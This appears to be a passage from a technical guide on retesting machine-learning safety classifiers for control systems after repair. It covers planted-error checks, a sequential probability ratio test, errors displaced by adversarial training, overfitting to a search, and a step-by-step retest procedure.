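Running the same search again adds little evidence that the repaired classifier has no errors left. Suppose it still labels unsafe states as safe in one region that covers a hundred-thousandth of the range, and the scores around that region don't guide the search toward it. A search that starts from 1,000 random states has a 99% chance of starting entirely outside the region, so it will probably miss it.

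When a search finds no errors, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search would have found an error that was there. Testers can measure this by planting errors. They copy the classifier, change the copy's label in 20 small regions where the correct label is known, and run the search on the copy. An empty result on the real classifier is almost no evidence if the search finds only two of the 20 planted errors, but it is meaningful evidence if the search finds 18, at least for errors of a similar size and kind.

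### A sequential test on fresh samples

Random samples give a result that doesn't depend on the skill of a search. Phan and colleagues used Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks samples one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The aim was to show that false safe labels make up no more than 0.2% of all samples. No test can separate 0.2% from 0.2001% with a reasonable number of samples, so theirs compares a good rate of p₀ = 0.1% with a bad rate of p₁ = 0.3%. After m samples with k errors, it computes

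R = [p₁ᵏ (1 − p₁)^(m−k)] / [p₀ᵏ (1 − p₀)^(m−k)],

which is how much more likely this result is under the bad rate than under the good one. The classifier passes when R falls to 1/99 and fails when R reaches 99. These limits keep the chance of each kind of wrong verdict to about 1%.

Each correct label multiplies R by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998, and each error multiplies it by 3. A classifier that makes no errors therefore passes after about 2,300 samples, and each error adds about 550 more. A classifier fails if it makes five errors in the first 450 samples. The test needs fewer samples when a classifier is clearly good or clearly bad. The paper's 48 tests also covered accuracy and simpler kinds of model, and only three of them needed more than 10,000 samples.

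The network with three layers and smooth (sigmoid) units was the only model that passed for all four systems. It needed 2,900 samples for the nerve cell and 2,300 for each of the others. A pass is evidence only that the rate is below 0.3%, because a classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.2% may pass or fail. Half of the samples were unsafe, so 0.3% of all samples is a false safe rate of 0.6% among the unsafe ones. A tester who cares about the false safe rate should draw only unsafe samples and apply the two rates to those. The paper reports this test for the networks as first trained, not after the repair loop.

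### New errors beside the repaired region

Repairing a classifier can move its errors instead of removing them. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied a general form of adversarial training. Developers choose regions of inputs and a required label for each. Training then lowers the ordinary average loss plus a multiple of the worst loss within each region, and stops once the worst loss in every region is below a limit δ.

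Their theorem states that the expected loss is then no higher inside the regions than outside. The argument is a chain:

loss inside ≤ δ ≤ average training loss ≤ loss outside.

The first step follows from the stopping rule, but the other two are assumptions. The theorem also can't show that the training made anything worse, because it compares the inside of the regions with the outside for one network and doesn't compare that network with an ordinarily trained one.

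A second argument does make that comparison. It assumes that a network's performance on one input doesn't depend on training inputs more than some distance K away, and that retraining by itself introduces no errors. If the special training makes the network perform worse on an input, that input must lie within K of one of the regions. (The paper prints the inequality for this distance the wrong way round, which contradicts its assumption.) The new errors should therefore gather just outside the borders, but the paper gives no value for K, so the argument doesn't establish how close to the borders they should be.

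The experiments are more persuasive. A wheeled robot had to follow a person from about a metre away, using a network that read 541 laser distances and chose one of seven movements. The researchers set three increasingly strict versions of a rule that the robot must never drive forward when an object was within 20 cm. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway and a gate.

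| Rule in training | When the network must not drive forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | Three neighbouring beams under 20 cm, all others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | One beam under 20 cm, all others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | One beam under 20 cm, all others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

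The ordinary network passed every scenario, although a search found an input for which it would drive the robot into a large object 10 cm away. The other three networks provably could not make that mistake, but they performed worse. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while moving forward, when its inputs come closest to the restricted regions.

A second network on the same robot recognised hand gestures from camera images. After adversarial training on changes of one step per colour value, it misread two gestures over seven scenarios, the same number as without such training. With changes of two steps, which people can't see, it misread 18, spread across all the scenarios.

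Neither network is a safety classifier, and seven scenarios on one robot are a small test. The level 3 result also has a simpler explanation than displaced errors. That network was right on only 57.3% of its own training samples, so it had failed to learn the task. But retraining also displaced errors in Phan and colleagues' nerve-cell classifier. The region labelled unsafe grew until it enclosed the earlier false safe states, and new false unsafe states appeared along its edge.

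### Repairs that fit the search or the test

Retraining on the results of one search mainly removes the errors that search can reach. Suppose a tester of the braking classifier always starts the search at speeds between 15 and 25 m/s, and a flexible model learns to classify every state in that range correctly. The same search now finds no errors, but the strips at lower and higher speeds are still there, and the false safe rate has only fallen from 2.4% to 1.5%.

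Something similar happens when a model learns to recognize patterns that a search leaves in its inputs. dmz suspected that this had happened to the injury classifier, which may have become more likely to flag oddly worded text. One of Croce and colleagues' adversarially trained digit networks looked robust until they tried a different search.

A less obvious problem is that reusing test data makes the best-scoring version of a classifier look better than it is. Suppose developers test 20 versions on the same 300 unsafe samples, and each version's actual false safe rate is 1%. Each version has a 4.9% chance of making no errors. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version makes no errors. Real versions resemble each other, so the chance is lower, but the best score will still overstate that version's performance.

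Errors found by search can't serve as a random test set either, and here the bias can make the error rate look too high. In another of their examples, Quindlen and colleagues estimated a classifier's error by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test. As they added samples, the estimate rose while the true error fell. The method had picked samples near the boundary, so hard cases made up a growing share of the data. A separate random set gave a good estimate.

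### Training methods that limit the damage

Retraining can avoid these side effects. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained their power-grid classifier on inputs it had misclassified, with the correct labels, its accuracy on ordinary test points rose. Lechner and colleagues instead imposed a single label on each region. That rule was sound, since a robot shouldn't drive into an object 20 cm away, but the training gave the network no extra examples of what to do just outside each region.

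This suggests adding correctly labelled safe inputs near each false safe one, so that the classifier learns where the unsafe region ends. Phan and colleagues' search found false unsafe states but discarded them. Keeping them might have limited the number of false unsafe labels for the powertrain, though nobody appears to have tried this.

A different approach is to smooth the score near the boundary. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, trained classifiers to recognise failures, such as a collision, from a robot's camera images. They took points between the representations of safe and failed states, and added the penalty

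(‖∇h‖ − λ)²

to the training loss, where h is the score and λ is a chosen slope. The penalty is lowest when the score changes at the same steady rate everywhere between the two classes. If that works, raising the threshold by some amount t moves the boundary by about t/λ wherever it lies, which makes the threshold a more predictable tool. The paper doesn't compare classifiers with and without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

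It did test another kind of retraining. Each safety filter processed images with a large vision model, which the researchers either kept fixed or trained further along with the filter. In 16 of 18 comparisons, further training reduced the number of time steps the robot spent in a failed state. With a simple simulated car, the best filter cut failed time steps from 8.2 per run to 0.6, and the car reached its goal in 98% of runs with or without the filter. In a harder driving task, the safest filter cut them from 61 to 19, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 100% to 24%.

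A better classifier didn't always lead to a better filter, either. For a humanoid robot that had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, one retrained classifier's scores correlated with the true labels at 0.62. With the filter built on the same vision model, there were 5.3 failed steps per run, compared with 5.0 without a filter. With another vision model, the correlation was only 0.54, but there were 0.4 failed steps per run with the filter. After a repair, developers therefore need to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

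### A retest procedure

A retest needs random samples to estimate how common the remaining errors are, and a search for the worst ones. The developers should write down the limits on acceptable errors before the first repair, so that they don't change the limits after a disappointing result.

1. **Set the limits.** Fix the highest acceptable false safe rate, the highest acceptable share of safe inputs labelled unsafe, and the number of repair rounds. Reserve one search method for testing and never train on its results while it has that role.
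2. **Replay the known errors.** Run the repaired classifier on every false safe input found so far, and on safe inputs close to them. A failure means that the repair didn't work. A pass means little, because the classifier has trained on many of these inputs.
3. **Draw fresh samples.** Run the sequential test on new unsafe inputs from the same source as those in use. Measure the false unsafe share on new safe inputs, and report it separately for the area around the repaired errors.
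4. **Run the reserved search.** It should work differently from the one used in training. If training used gradients, for example, the reserved search could walk along the boundary using labels alone. Run it on the old classifier too, with the same starting points and the same budget. If it finds nothing in the old classifier, whose errors are known, it is too weak to say anything about the new one.
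5. **Test the whole system.** Measure how often it fails and how often it still gets its work done.
6. **Retire what the test has used up.** If the developers train on any error from steps 3 or 4, the next round needs new random samples and another search method, or at least new starting points.

The stopping rule has to account for repeated attempts. If each test gives a bad classifier a 1% chance of passing, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is up to 18%. Developers who plan five rounds can limit the chance to 0.2% in each, which keeps the total at or below 1%. With the rates used above, a classifier that makes no errors then needs about 3,100 samples to pass instead of 2,300.

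Repair can end when one version passes the sequential test, keeps its false unsafe share within the limit, and the reserved search finds no serious error in it within the search budget. Repair should also end, without a release, when the planned rounds run out or the false unsafe share reaches its limit. Developers have reason to stop even earlier if the search keeps finding as many errors as before, as it did with the powertrain. They should then go back to the cause of the errors and consider a more flexible model, a new sensor or a better label source, because another round of the same training is unlikely to help.
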